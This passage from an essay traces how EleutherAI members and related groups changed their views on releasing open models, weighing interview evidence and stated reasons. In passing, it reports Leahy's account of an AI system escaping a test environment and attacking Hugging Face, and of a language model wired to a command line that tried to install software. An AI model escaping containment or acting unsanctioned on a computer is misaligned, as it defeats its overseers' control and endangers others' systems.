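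Biderman has changed her emphasis more than her position. In its original post, EleutherAI said little about reducing the harm from its own models because it assumed that most of the harm would happen anyway. Since then, Biderman has helped Kapoor and colleagues assess the harm from open models, and she came up with the idea for Deep Ignorance. That project suggests she still believes in open weights but thinks they can cause harm.

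Nora Belrose was more combative in a comment for EleutherAI's retrospective at the end of 2022. She wrote that too many people who care about alignment think open models are bad for the world, because they speed up AI or might fall into the wrong hands, and that she disagreed "pretty strongly". She also praised EleutherAI as by far the most transparent organisation working on interpretability and alignment.

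In her essay against a pause, published the following year, she was hopeful because researchers have access to every number inside a neural network. Leahy stressed in 2023 that nobody knew what those numbers meant. Both were right about the facts, but they disagreed about how much control a person has over a system that is fully visible and poorly understood. Most of their disagreement about openness follows from that.

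Shivanshu Purohit, who helped lead the new institute, said after GPT-4 came out that people had "finally" started to wonder whether models were "getting too powerful" (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 087*). He was describing other people's doubts, and the remark doesn't establish whether he shared them. He also thought that an open alternative to OpenAI's models might appear very soon.

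### The reasons they gave

| Reason | Who gave it | What they did or concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers must be free to delay a release | Leahy, 2019 | Withheld his copy of GPT-2 |
| Volunteers didn't finish the dull work | Leahy and Biderman, 2022 | Leahy started a company; Biderman found money to pay people |
| Safety research might produce a dangerous discovery | Leahy, 2022 | Made secrecy the default at Conjecture |
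| Models were becoming much more capable | Leahy, 2023; O'Brien, 2026 | Leahy opposed releasing future systems; O'Brien expected filtering to fail as models improve |
| Research findings | Belrose, 2023; O'Brien, 2026 | Belrose argued against a pause; O'Brien thought his paper had been too optimistic about filtering |
| Harm that had already happened | LAION, 2024 | Checked its data against lists of known abuse images, but still defended open datasets |

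Most of the departures of 2022 happened because the work was unpaid, which is a separate issue from what people should publish. Later accounts can obscure this. The introduction to Leahy's Clearer Thinking interview says that he moved from EleutherAI's open model of working to a closed one with AI advancing at "breakneck speed". A year earlier, he had talked mainly about volunteers who wouldn't fix bugs. The earlier account is better evidence of why he left, because he gave it closer to the event and before GPT-4 drew wide attention to the speed of AI progress.

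More capable models changed what people thought should be released. Leahy and O'Brien both became more cautious without giving up an earlier principle, since they had already thought that whether to release a model depended on what it could do. O'Brien still wants open models to succeed. The same reasoning can therefore lead one person to oppose future releases and another to look for better safeguards.

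The misuse of EleutherAI's own models had surprisingly little to do with why members' views changed. WormGPT, GPT-4chan and the death of the Chai user don't appear among the reasons in the table. Leahy did talk about misuse, but nearly all his examples involved models from companies that keep their weights private. In 2023 he mentioned spam accounts that had accidentally posted messages identifying themselves as OpenAI language models. In 2026 he talked about chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. Ashby reports that he also described an OpenAI system that escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

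Leahy told one story about an open model. Years before ChatGPT, a visitor to "our Discord server", presumably EleutherAI's, announced that he had connected a language model to his computer's command line and that it was trying to install software. Leahy was amused but asked him what he was doing. Nobody was hurt, but the visitor had needed no one's permission, and by 2023 Leahy thought that a future system run in the same way could be catastrophic.

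Research findings made Belrose less worried about progress continuing, but O'Brien is the clearest example of a member who became more cautious because of results from the open research itself.

### Gao, Black and the other groups

Leo Gao's and Sid Black's views on openness are much harder to determine. According to EleutherAI, Gao kept taking part in alignment discussions on its server after he moved to OpenAI. He also co-wrote the October 2022 paper by Phang and colleagues, so he was willing to recommend doing research in public while working for a company that did most of its research in private. But the paper is about how a group works, and endorsing it doesn't commit him to supporting the release of any particular model.

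Black worked under Conjecture's secrecy rules, but he could have accepted them, and even thought them sensible for that company, without believing that GPT-NeoX-20B should have stayed private. Neither man's choice of employer is good evidence of his views on open weights.

At LAION and BigScience, the clearest statements on openness came from the groups rather than from individual members. LAION kept defending openness after the Stanford study, when doing so was harder, but this doesn't show whether the abuse images troubled some volunteers enough that they quietly left. BigScience's licence, written before ChatGPT's release, records a compromise among hundreds of people, some of whom must have wanted fewer restrictions and others more. The workshop then ended, so its participants never had to agree on a new position once models became stronger.

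This leaves about half a dozen people out of many hundreds, nearly all from EleutherAI and most well known. Those who give interviews usually have an organisation to promote or a past decision to defend, so they have reason to make their views sound consistent. Leahy runs a campaign against superintelligence, and Biderman leads an institute that depends on support for open research.

Ordinary members had less reason to explain their views. Of the eight comments from members and teams in EleutherAI's 2022 retrospective, only two gave a clear opinion on open models: Belrose's and that of Wes Brown, who called himself "a big believer in open models". EleutherAI had asked people who were still on good terms with it, so someone who had left because of GPT-4chan is unlikely to have commented.

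A survey would be much better evidence if it included people who had stopped contributing. The questions should cover what people thought when they joined, what they think now and what changed their minds. There should be separate questions about weights, training data and research in public, because someone who regrets publishing a model may still be glad that people built it in a channel anyone could read.
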